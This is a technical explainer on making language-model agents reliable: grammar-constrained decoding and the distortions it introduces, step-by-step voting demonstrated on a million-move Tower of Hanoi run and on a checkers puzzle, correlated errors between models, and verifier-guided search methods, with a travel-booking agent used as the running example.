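Constrained decoding removes tokens that would break the required form of the output, however probable they are, whereas truncation removes tokens with low probability. Agents need this because other programs read their tool calls, and one missing bracket can make a call unreadable.

### From a schema to a mask

Most tool calls use JSON, a text format that puts named fields between braces. A JSON schema lists the fields that must be present and what each may contain. Suppose the travel software offers two tools and expects calls like this one:

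`{"tool": "search_flights", "date": "2026-11-12"}`

The schema requires the tool to be "search_flights" or "search_hotels", and the date to be four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens. Before the model starts, the software compiles the schema into an automaton, a table that lists the characters allowed in each state and the state each character leads to. Formats that allow brackets to nest to any depth also need a parser to keep track of which brackets are still open.

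The software then repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary.
2. The software works out which tokens could continue a valid output from the current state. This list is the mask.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest, as in truncation.
4. It draws a token and moves to the next state.

| Output so far | What the mask allows next |
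|---|---|
| Nothing | An opening brace |
| `{"tool": "` | The start of either tool name |
| `{"tool": "search_` | The start of "flights" or "hotels" |
| `{"tool": "search_flights", "date": "2026-11-` | Digits |
| The complete call | The end of the output |

If the model's most probable opening is "Sure, I'll look for flights", the mask excludes "Sure" and the call begins with a brace.

A model's tokens often don't match the grammar's units, because one tool name may take several tokens. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain how masking software handles this with a lexer, which follows the characters within the current unit, and a parser, which advances only when a unit is complete. For example, after the model writes "search_", the lexer has narrowed the options to two names, but the parser's state has not changed since before the name began.

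### Valid form, wrong content

A mask can't catch the wrong date in the Lisbon booking, because that date is well formed. A stricter schema could exclude impossible dates, such as 31 November, but it could exclude the 21st only if the software already had the correct departure date.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a test in which the model must write a formula for the cost of hiring a vehicle for several hours, some of them free. When a mask constrained its output, the model wrote a well-formed formula that charged for the free hours. Without the mask, it reasoned in words first, but its formula contained a syntax error.

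The mask also can't guarantee that the output is finished. A text field can continue indefinitely, and if the model reaches its length limit inside one, the closing quotation mark and brace never appear. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured how often six open models produced valid output in four common formats:

| Format | Valid without a mask | Valid with a mask |
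|---|---|---|
| JSON | 65.0% | 96.2% |
| XML | 60.7% | 97.0% |
| Markdown | 46.5% | 94.3% |
| LaTeX | 50.5% | 81.4% |

Outputs cut off at the length limit probably account for much of the remainder. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates for four small models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, between 90.8% and 98% of their masked JSON outputs were valid.

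The schemas in these tests had little more than a field for reasoning and one for the answer. Schemas in working software can be much larger. Cruz (2026), in *ATLAS-RTC*, cites JSONSchemaBench, a benchmark of real-world schemas, as evidence that models don't reliably satisfy such schemas even with constrained decoding.

Commercial providers sell constrained decoding as "structured outputs". In Lee and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's interface could enforce all four formats, while the interfaces for Claude and Grok could enforce only JSON. Enforcing a format did not guarantee a useful answer. Under an XML mask, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.9% to 29.5%, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Requesting the same format without the mask lowered accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest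 that OpenAI had trained the model for structured output in JSON, and that this training did not carry over to other grammars.

### How masking distorts choices

A mask allows any token that can lead to valid output, even if the model is unlikely to continue that way. Suppose the flight search has a filter field that accepts only "direct" and "nonrefundable", and the traveller wants a flight without stops. The model gives the token "direct" a probability of 0.1 and "non" a probability of 0.9, because "nonstop" is the most likely word. The field doesn't accept "nonstop", but the mask allows "non" because "nonrefundable" also starts with it. After "non", the mask allows only "refundable", even though the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

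With the mask, the agent therefore asks for a nonrefundable ticket 90% of the time. Without it, the model would write "nonrefundable" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. If the model has a 0.9 chance of ending the value correctly after "direct", it would write "direct" as the whole value with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. "Nonrefundable" would then make up only 0.009/0.099, or about 9%, of the valid outputs.

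A general formula gives the size of the distortion. Let $\alpha_t$ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step t. If the model gives a valid output x the probability p(x), the masked model produces it with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\alpha_1\,\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_n}$$

Masking raises the probability most for outputs that the model was least likely to complete validly. For "nonrefundable", $\alpha_1$ is 1 and $\alpha_2$ is 0.01, so the mask multiplies its probability by 100.

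The distortion can occur even with ordinary probabilities. Özgü and colleagues use a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with a one. If the model chooses every digit with equal probability, each of these 17 strings should appear one time in 17. A masked model produces 00000 half the time, because it starts with a zero half the time and the mask then forces the other four digits to be zeros.

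In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) may have found a milder form of the same problem. They asked four small models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then masked those words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, although a person would find the substitutes just as easy to use.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

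Grammar-aligned decoding aims to produce valid outputs with the same relative frequencies as the unmasked model. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which generates complete outputs without a mask and discards the invalid ones. This would take about ten attempts per valid output in the flight-filter example, and could take thousands for a long output in a strict format.

A faster method would adjust each token's probability as the model writes:

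$$q^*(v) \propto p(v)\,c(v)$$

c(v) is the probability that the output would turn out valid if the model continued without a mask after token v. In the example, "non" gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 and "direct" gets 0.1 × 0.9, which restores the 9% and 91%. The difficulty is that an exact c(v) requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes an approximation called ASAp. Like masking, ASAp starts by assuming that every allowed token will lead to valid output. Whenever a sample reaches an invalid token, ASAp subtracts the probability of that invalid sequence from its estimates, which approach the true c(v) as samples accumulate.

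*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares methods by how far they go back after an invalid token. Masking goes back one token, and ASAp restarts the whole output. The paper's own method returns to a randomly chosen earlier point, most often a recent token where the model was uncertain. This is faster but makes the output distribution somewhat less accurate.

Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by training a small model to predict c(v). For each grammar, they generate 1,000 outputs without a mask and record whether each one parses. The small model learns from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. In tests on database queries and logical expressions, their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. Their method's divergence from the correct distribution was between a quarter and a fifth of masking's. ASAp's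 was about twice masking's, so an approximate correction can increase the divergence.

Another remedy is to train the language model to suit the grammar, as in *GrammarRL* (2026). This raised masked greedy decoding scores by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes.

### The dispute over reasoning

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models lost accuracy when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Researchers have since disagreed about whether masking is the cause.

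Banerjee and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a grammar that allows only an answer to hurt performance. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. If the grammar allows only "0" or "1", the model has to solve the whole problem before its first token. They prove that, if a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is true, the model then can't solve some problems, such as determining whether a path connects two points in any given road network. A model that can write out intermediate steps doesn't have this limitation.

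CRANE extends the grammar so that the model can write free text before its answer. The mask is off while the model reasons and on while it writes the answer. CRANE was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the other methods on symbolic mathematics and logic problems.

The proof doesn't cover a schema that includes a text field for reasoning, but Reddy and colleagues found large losses with such a schema too. Their JSON format had a list of steps before the answer. They argue that a model about to write "The answer is 14" gives an opening brace very little probability, and that forcing such tokens puts the model in an unfamiliar context where its later choices are worse. When asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, for example, the masked model answered 27 instead of 14.

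In draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first writes a solution with no mask. It then writes the JSON in a second pass, under a mask and with the draft in its context. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems used in the sampling experiments, this raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 15.24% to 39.04% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 86.43% to 95.15% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

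Part of the gain comes from generating more tokens. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of tokens on MATH-500, the advantage for a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank from 23.2 points to 3.4. The second pass also loses some correct answers. In four models, it preserved 73% to 84% of correct drafts and corrected at most 3.3% of wrong ones.

#### The request and the mask

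A model that answers in JSON has usually been given both an instruction to use the format and a mask. Lee and colleagues tested the two separately. Averaged over their six open models, accuracy was 61.5% with no required format, 57.3% when the prompt asked for one, and 55.7% when they added a mask, so most of the loss came from the request. One likely reason is that models reason less when they have to format their answers, since 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free ones. Losses of correct answers were also greatest where length changed most.

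Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when they were asked to follow a format but no mask enforced it. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites another analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Reddy and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MATH-500 and found the opposite. The request lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and the mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Their models were older, which may explain some of the difference, but scoring may explain more. Lee and colleagues found that automatic matching missed correct answers surrounded by formatting, so they used a language model to judge whether answers were equivalent. Reddy and colleagues' masked scores in this comparison are also identical to their strict scores, which count invalid outputs as wrong. But at least 90% of the masked outputs were valid, so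 invalid outputs can account for only part of the loss.

#### The same reasoning, with and without a mask

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (October 2026) prove that a mask can't reduce the chance of a correct answer if the schema permits that answer and the reasoning before it is fixed. In the formula for q(x), each $\alpha_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by them can't lower the probability of a valid output.

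The theorem is compatible with the distortion in the flight-filter example. The mask raises the probability of the right value, "direct", from 9% to 10%, but it also raises the probability of a wrong value, "nonrefundable", from 0.9% to 90%. Without the mask, about 90% of outputs would be invalid, but software could retry until it got a valid one, which would be "direct" 91% of the time. The theorem counts an invalid output as just another wrong answer, but an agent can detect an invalid output far more easily than a valid but wrong one.

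Nguyen, Silva and colleagues compared masked and unmasked decoding with the same prompt and required format, using open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Masked decoding did at least as well in nearly every case, partly because the scoring was strict. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7% with masking, because almost none of its unmasked outputs parsed. The researchers counted JSON inside Markdown code markers as a failure, although many programs would accept it.

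A mask that enforced only the format changed little when models already followed the format. Most of the gains came from adding facts about the answer to the schema. One task was to join the last letters of four names. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then answered in JSON, it scored 53.6% with or without a format mask, and 71.0% when the mask also required the answer to have exactly four letters. In a typical correction, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a but wrote "oya" without the length requirement and "oyaa" with it.

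Despite these results, reasoning inside JSON can lower accuracy. With masks in both conditions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% on the same task when its reasoning was part of the JSON, and 65.2% when it reasoned freely first.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study held constant:

| Study | What changed between conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Whether the model could reason freely before the masked answer | Free reasoning better by up to 10 points |
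| Reddy and colleagues | Whether a free draft came before the JSON | Draft better by 2 to 25 points on GSM8K |
| Lee and colleagues | Whether a mask enforced a format already requested | Mask worse by 1.6 points |
| Nguyen, Silva and colleagues | Whether a mask enforced the same prompt and format | Mask usually equal or better |

All four are consistent with letting the model reason freely and masking only the final answer or tool call. Models with extended thinking already work this way if the mask applies only after the thinking ends. In Lee and colleagues' tests, turning on thinking nearly eliminated the loss on reasoning problems.

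### From valid calls to finished tasks

If 2% of calls were malformed and every malformed call ended the task, an agent would get through 50 calls only 36% of the time. In practice, a malformed call usually produces an error message, and the agent can try again. If a second attempt has the same independent 2% chance of failing, allowing one retry per call raises the chance of completing all 50 calls to 98%. Masking invalid tokens would then mainly save time, but it matters much more when the model makes the same formatting mistake on every attempt.

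In Cruz's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a controller masks tokens in the structural parts of a tool call, mostly leaves the values free, and can go back a few tokens after an error. It raised the share of calls that were valid on the first attempt from 28.3% to 58.3%. For the search tool, the share rose from 0% to 90%, so retries alone would probably not have helped there. If the three tools had equal numbers of trials, the search tool accounts for the entire net improvement. The evaluation had only 120 trials, and the controller made results worse when a value had to contain several lines of text.

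Cruz measured single calls, so the experiment doesn't show whether valid calls lead to more completed tasks. Task completion is likely to improve less than validity, because a mask prevents errors that software can easily detect but doesn't prevent wrong dates and names. The mask may also hide a useful signal, since malformed output can be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong too.

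## Voting on each step: a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi

If a wrong date is an unlucky sample, voting among several attempts at the same step can correct it, while a grammar can't. Researchers have tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. Eight disks take 255 moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575.

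### Failure at eight disks

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the puzzle to test thinking models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to list every move in one reply. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and beyond that their accuracy fell to almost zero. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

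Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test penalised models for leaving long lists unfinished. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, most of the models' programs were correct, but he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

As Shojaee and colleagues replied, unfinished lists can't explain most of the failures, because the first wrong move came long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Random sampling was not the main cause either. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time with ordinary sampling but failed at temperature 0.

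In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of output length more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more, so shorter outputs were not enough when nothing corrected wrong moves.

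### One call for each move

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported that their system, MAKER, had solved the 20-disk puzzle without a single wrong move. MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
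- Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model replies with its move and the resulting position, which the software copies into the next prompt. No call contains the full history, so the context never grows and the model can't imitate its earlier mistakes. However, if the software passes on a wrong position, every later call starts from it, and the model lacks the information to detect the error.

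MAKER therefore tries to get every step right before it moves on. It samples answers to the same prompt until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly. The software discards any answer with the wrong length or format before counting it.

### How large a lead the vote needs

Let p be the probability that a single attempt is right. The worst case for voting is that all wrong attempts agree, so that one wrong answer has the whole remaining probability of 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The swapped sequence has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so its probability is $((1-p)/p)^k$ times that of the original. This is true of every such sequence, so the right answer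 wins with probability

$$P(\text{step correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If p is 0.99 and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps.

A task of s steps succeeds if every vote does, so its success rate is this probability raised to the power s. Setting the result equal to a target t and solving for k gives the smallest lead that is large enough, where the half-brackets mean rounding up:

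$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s}-1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)} \right\rceil$$

For a 90% chance of a perfect run with 20 disks, the formulas give these values:

| Step error rate | Lead needed (k) | Chance of a perfect run | Chance if k were one lower | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 97.6% | 80% | 10.5 million |
| 1% | 4 | 98.9% | 34% | 4.3 million |
| 0.1% | 3 | 99.9% | 35% | 3.2 million |

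Without voting, a model that made errors on 0.1% of moves would have a chance of less than one in $10^{455}$ of getting every move right. To have a 90% chance, it could make only about one error in ten million moves.

The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s times that logarithm. At an error rate of 1%, each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong result 99 times less likely, so the task can be about 99 times as long. A lead of four is enough for about 10 million steps, and a lead of five for about a billion.

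### Why longer calls cost more

The same voting could in principle work on longer pieces of the task, with each call making m moves. But two answers would then count as the same vote only if they matched on all m moves. At a step error rate of 1%, a call that makes 1,000 moves gets them all right only about once in 23,000 attempts. Wrong answers rarely match either, because they contain different mistakes in different places, so the software has to keep sampling.

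Meyerson and colleagues estimate the expected cost of the whole task as

$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{c\,s\,k_{\min}}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}$$

where c is the cost of generating one step. Because m is in the exponent, cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. At an error rate of 1%, making 100 moves per call costs about twice as much as making one, even though the required lead is slightly smaller. Making 1,000 moves per call costs about 17,000 times as much. The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same within a long answer, whereas the running-sum experiments suggest it would fall.

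Voting doesn't always help, even when each step is small. It barely helped in the running-sum experiments, where every attempt continued the same long history without written reasoning. MAKER's attempts also share a prompt, but that prompt contains only one position, and the model works through the move before answering, so its mistakes are more likely to be slips that vary from one attempt to the next.

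### The 20-disk run

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on random moves from the puzzle. Small models without extended thinking had error rates comparable to more advanced reasoning models, and cost less. The team chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which made errors on the order of one move in 1,000. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong in both runs. This is reassuring, but at that error rate each run would contain only about ten errors. The result rules out errors that always recur among the tested moves, but a few moves elsewhere in the puzzle could still be hard.

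The full run used a k of 3. The first attempt at each move used a temperature of 0, and the others used 0.1. The first three rounds of voting accounted for nearly all the cost, because few moves needed more. A simpler rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle perfectly.

Meyerson and colleagues report only one full run, but it contained more than a million votes. If the vote failed on three moves in a million, the chance of a perfect run would be only 4%.

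#### Discarding suspicious answers

The model usually chose a move in a few hundred tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, roughly a hundred times the usual rate. In one of them, the model overlooked that the smallest disk was on top of disk 2 and treated disk 2 as free to move. It therefore found three legal moves when the strategy should have left exactly one, and it repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. In its final settings, MAKER discarded any answer over 750 tokens.

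Long answers were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate, but doing so reduced correlated errors, which recur when the model tries the same step again. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such moves in the whole puzzle. There were many more when the software accepted long answers, especially when it also repaired malformed ones. Discarding malformed answers reduced the number.

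The format check also rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it caught some wrong answers as well as badly formatted ones. A developer would have to write a different check for another task.

#### The move that took 18 rounds

Move 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. Disk 1 was on the first peg, disk 13 was alone on the second, and the third held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the published wrong answers, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk on the third peg and moved disk 13 there.

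The wrong attempts put disk 13 at different positions in the stack, so the exact-match rule counted them as two different answers. This split the wrong votes, and the right answer eventually won. When Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples afterwards, its lead kept growing.

A single move of this kind can ruin a run. Suppose the right answer to one move has a probability of 60% and a single wrong answer has the other 40%. With k at 3, the vote chooses the wrong answer 23% of the time, and the run then fails even if every other move is right. A larger k would fix this. But if the right answer has a probability of only 45%, a larger k makes things worse, because the vote becomes more likely to choose the wrong answer.

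The average error rate is therefore not enough to predict whether voting will work. Voting can correct the errors if the model has a 0.1% chance of error on every move, but not if it always gets the same one move in a thousand wrong, and the average is 0.1% in both cases.

### A shorter puzzle where voting failed

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found the second pattern in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a single row have to change places. They again supplied the strategy, asked for one move per call and required a lead of three votes. These are the success rates for OpenAI's o4-mini over 50 runs at each size:

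| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One attempt per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting that could carry a model through a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi failed within 200 moves of a checkers puzzle. On most moves of the checkers puzzle, o4-mini made almost no errors, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. When a checker joined a long row of its own colour, the model tended to leave one checker out of the new position. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes a position easier to copy. With up to 12 disks, Pushkin and Abbé measured an error rate of at most 8% on any move. They suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

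Their method, LEAD, gives the model more context when its answers differ. It first samples several answers for the current move and accepts the answer if they are all the same. Otherwise, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position or the one before it. LEAD discards sequences that contradict a move already made and chooses the current move by a vote among the rest.

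Starting earlier can help because a model may get a hard move right as part of a sequence. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started from that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two or three moves earlier.

LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting on puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour. It also can't correct a mistake that all the first samples share. For the largest puzzles, Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of first samples to 70 to make a false consensus less likely.

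### Votes among different models

The hard moves were largely different for each model, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could help. Meyerson and colleagues also recommend varying the attempts, either by using several models or by rewording the prompt each time. Whether this works depends on how often different models make the same mistake.

Different language models often make the same errors on factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on multiple-choice tests and found substantial agreement even when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

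In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

Consistency within each model does not solve this problem either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested gpt-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When gpt-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it across many samples. The numbers are small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

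*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models make the same error over repeated runs. It pairs every run of one model with every run of the other, keeps the pairs in which at least one answer is wrong, and calculates the fraction of these in which both answers are wrong in the same way. A developer could apply the same measure to the steps of a task before paying for a vote among several models.

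These results come mainly from tests of knowledge, where models trained on similar text may share the same misconceptions. Leaving a checker out of a row is a mistake in carrying out a procedure, and a vote among models may help more with such mistakes than with misconceptions. Pushkin and Abbé did not test such a vote.

### Tasks without a fixed procedure

A short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi without any model calls. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to test whether model calls can stay reliable over a very long task. They made the task unusually suitable for voting by supplying the strategy and dividing the work into steps in advance. Each position contained nearly everything the next call needed, and software could easily tell whether two answers were the same.

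They removed some of this help in a small experiment on multiplication. The model itself proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and further calls voted on the splits and the answers. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The task was less regular, but each problem still had one exact answer.

Dividing the work may help little by itself on tasks that involve tools. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), which did not test voting, compared agents that planned one tool call at a time with agents that planned the whole task and revised the plan only when necessary. On questions that required looking up and combining data, planning one call at a time was not consistently more accurate but used substantially more tokens.

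In the Lisbon booking, software could easily hold a vote on the departure date, because it can check whether two attempts give the same date. Voting on the email to the client is harder, since two good emails will rarely match word for word. Another model could judge whether they mean the same thing, but it could also make mistakes. Voting can also pick the wrong date. If 90% of attempts misread the traveller's "12/11" as 11 December, a vote that requires a lead of three would choose that date 99.9% of the time.

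## Scoring partial solutions and searching among them

Unlike voting, which only compares attempts with each other, a verifier checks them against a separate standard, such as the rules of logic, a set of tests, or what a trained model has learned about good and bad solutions. A verifier that can score partial solutions can also guide the model as it writes. The model proposes several next steps, the verifier scores each resulting partial solution, and software chooses which ones the model continues.

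### Beams, rollouts, particles and backtracking

Beam search can also work on whole steps, ranking them by a verifier's scores instead of the model's probabilities. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) defines this search by the number of candidates, K, and the number of survivors, b. If K is 8 and b is 2, the model writes eight first steps and the software keeps the two with the highest scores. The model then writes four next steps for each survivor, making eight candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the survivors are complete solutions.

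Lookahead scores a candidate step by what comes after it. The model continues each candidate for a few more steps, producing a rollout, and the software picks the candidate whose rollout scores best. It adds only that candidate step to the solution, discards the rollouts, and repeats from there.

Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, replace the fixed cut-off with a random draw. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) sets out the loop for N partial solutions, the particles:

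1. The model adds one step to each particle.
2. The software gives each particle a weight, its new score divided by its score before the step.
3. It draws N particles in proportion to their weights. It can draw the same particle several times.

Suppose four particles all had a score of 0.4, and after the next step they score 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Their weights are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so each draw picks them with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Over four draws, each of the last two has a 41% chance of surviving, whereas beam search with two survivors would always drop them.

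Backtracking deletes recent text and lets the model try again. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tested it on passages where a language model had made a mistake, cutting each passage just before the wrong token. When the model continued from there, only 33% of its completions were correct, and greedy decoding did no better than nucleus sampling. Deleting four more tokens before continuing raised the figure to 59%, and deleting eight raised it to 79%. The earlier tokens had apparently led the model into the mistake, so resampling only the wrong token was often not enough.

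### A dead end with the best score

Suppose the travel agent drafts the Lisbon trip before it books anything, and the flight and hotel together may cost at most €600. The verifier gives cheap flights a high score. It scores a complete plan 1 if the plan is within the limit and 0 otherwise.

| Flight | Score of the partial plan | Cheapest hotel open on arrival | Total | Score of the complete plan |
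|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: €100, lands at 2 a.m. | 0.9 | €540 | €640 | 0 |
| B: €130, lands at 3 a.m. | 0.8 | €540 | €670 | 0 |
| C: €220, lands at 2 p.m. | 0.5 | €330 | €550 | 1 |

An agent that takes the best-scoring step chooses flight A and then finds no hotel it can afford. Beam search that keeps two candidates keeps A and B, so it drops C, the only workable flight, before considering any hotels. A one-step lookahead tries a hotel with each flight and chooses C. A particle method that starts with one particle per flight keeps at least one copy of C 54% of the time. When it does, A and B get zero weight in the next round, leaving only C.

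With three survivors, the beam search would have succeeded, but one more cheap night flight would make it fail again. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove that for any number of survivors, some task has enough such decoys to push out the only good path at the first step. They also prove that lookahead can't detect a reward that comes just after the rollout ends. In the worst case, an agent that looks two steps ahead in a 100-step task misses 33 rewards of the largest possible size.

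The proof about beam search allows scores that don't reflect what happens later. A verifier that gave flight A a score of zero, because no affordable hotel goes with it, would make beam search work here. The practical question is how often real scores are misleading in this way.

### How soon agents leave the right path

Wang and colleagues measured this with questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts. For instance, to find where a film's director studied, the agent goes from the film to the director and then to a university. They gave the agent a part of the database that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not cause a failure. They used three sets of questions (CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA), two existing agent programs, and four models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

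Within each combination, only the rule for choosing the next link changed. The agent took the link with the best score, ran a beam search with eight paths, looked two steps ahead, or used the researchers' own method, FLARE. From each position s, FLARE simulates 16 paths of up to three links. To decide which link a to explore next, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}}$$

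Q(s,a) is the average score of the simulated paths that used the link, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s,a) is the number of times the simulations took the link. The square root is larger for links that FLARE has rarely tried, and c, set to 1.4, controls its weight. A language model scores each simulated path as a whole, and the software includes that score in the average for every link on the path. The agent then follows the link with the best average and plans again from the new position.

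| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Still reached the answer after an error | Correct on CWQ | Correct on GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% | 79.0% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% | 87.8% |

A trap is a link that scores among the best but leads away from the answer. Agents that judged each step on its own usually left the right path by the second step and rarely returned. The first choice seems to have caused most of the failures. When the researchers forced a correct first link, all the methods did about equally well, and when they forced a trap as the first link, all of them failed.

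The trap rates can't apply to all the questions. On GrailQA, the best-score rule took a trap 58.7% of the time and recovered from 4.8% of its errors. At those rates, it could answer at most about 44% of the questions correctly, but it answered 76.5% correctly. The rates probably describe only questions where the researchers could construct a trap.

The differences in accuracy are also smaller than the differences in behaviour. Lookahead beat beam search by about three percentage points on average, but with one of the two agent programs it did slightly worse on GrailQA for all four models. Most CWQ questions need only two to four links, so lookahead's advantage amounts to about one extra correct step, and the study is better evidence about early choices than about long tasks.

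The four models date from 2024 and don't use extended thinking, and training may now supply some of what the search added. The study also included 200 household tasks in ALFWorld. An agent that chose one action at a time completed 61.3% of them, compared with 66.7% for beam search and 77.8% for FLARE. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% without a search tree, which is less than one task behind FLARE.

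Lookahead also needs a way to try out actions without committing to them. Following a link in a database changes nothing, and a travel agent can price hotels before it books one. But it can't find out how a client will react to an email without sending it.

### Exact checkers and learned scorers

A proof checker, such as the one in Lean, accepts only correct proofs. A test suite also gives a definite result, but only for the cases it runs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Tests also usually need a program that runs, which makes them hard to use on half-finished work.

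Most tasks have neither, so developers train a model to do the scoring. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers for school mathematics problems. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps, and Lightman and colleagues developed step-level feedback further in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Models that score steps became known as process reward models. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a newer type that writes out its reasoning before judging a step.

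The model itself can also generate training data for a step scorer. The software has the model finish the same partial solution many times and records how often the result is right. If three of ten completions succeed, the partial solution gets a value of about 0.3. A scorer trained on such values estimates the chance of eventual success, the quantity needed in the flight example. But its estimates contain errors, and a search uses them at every step.

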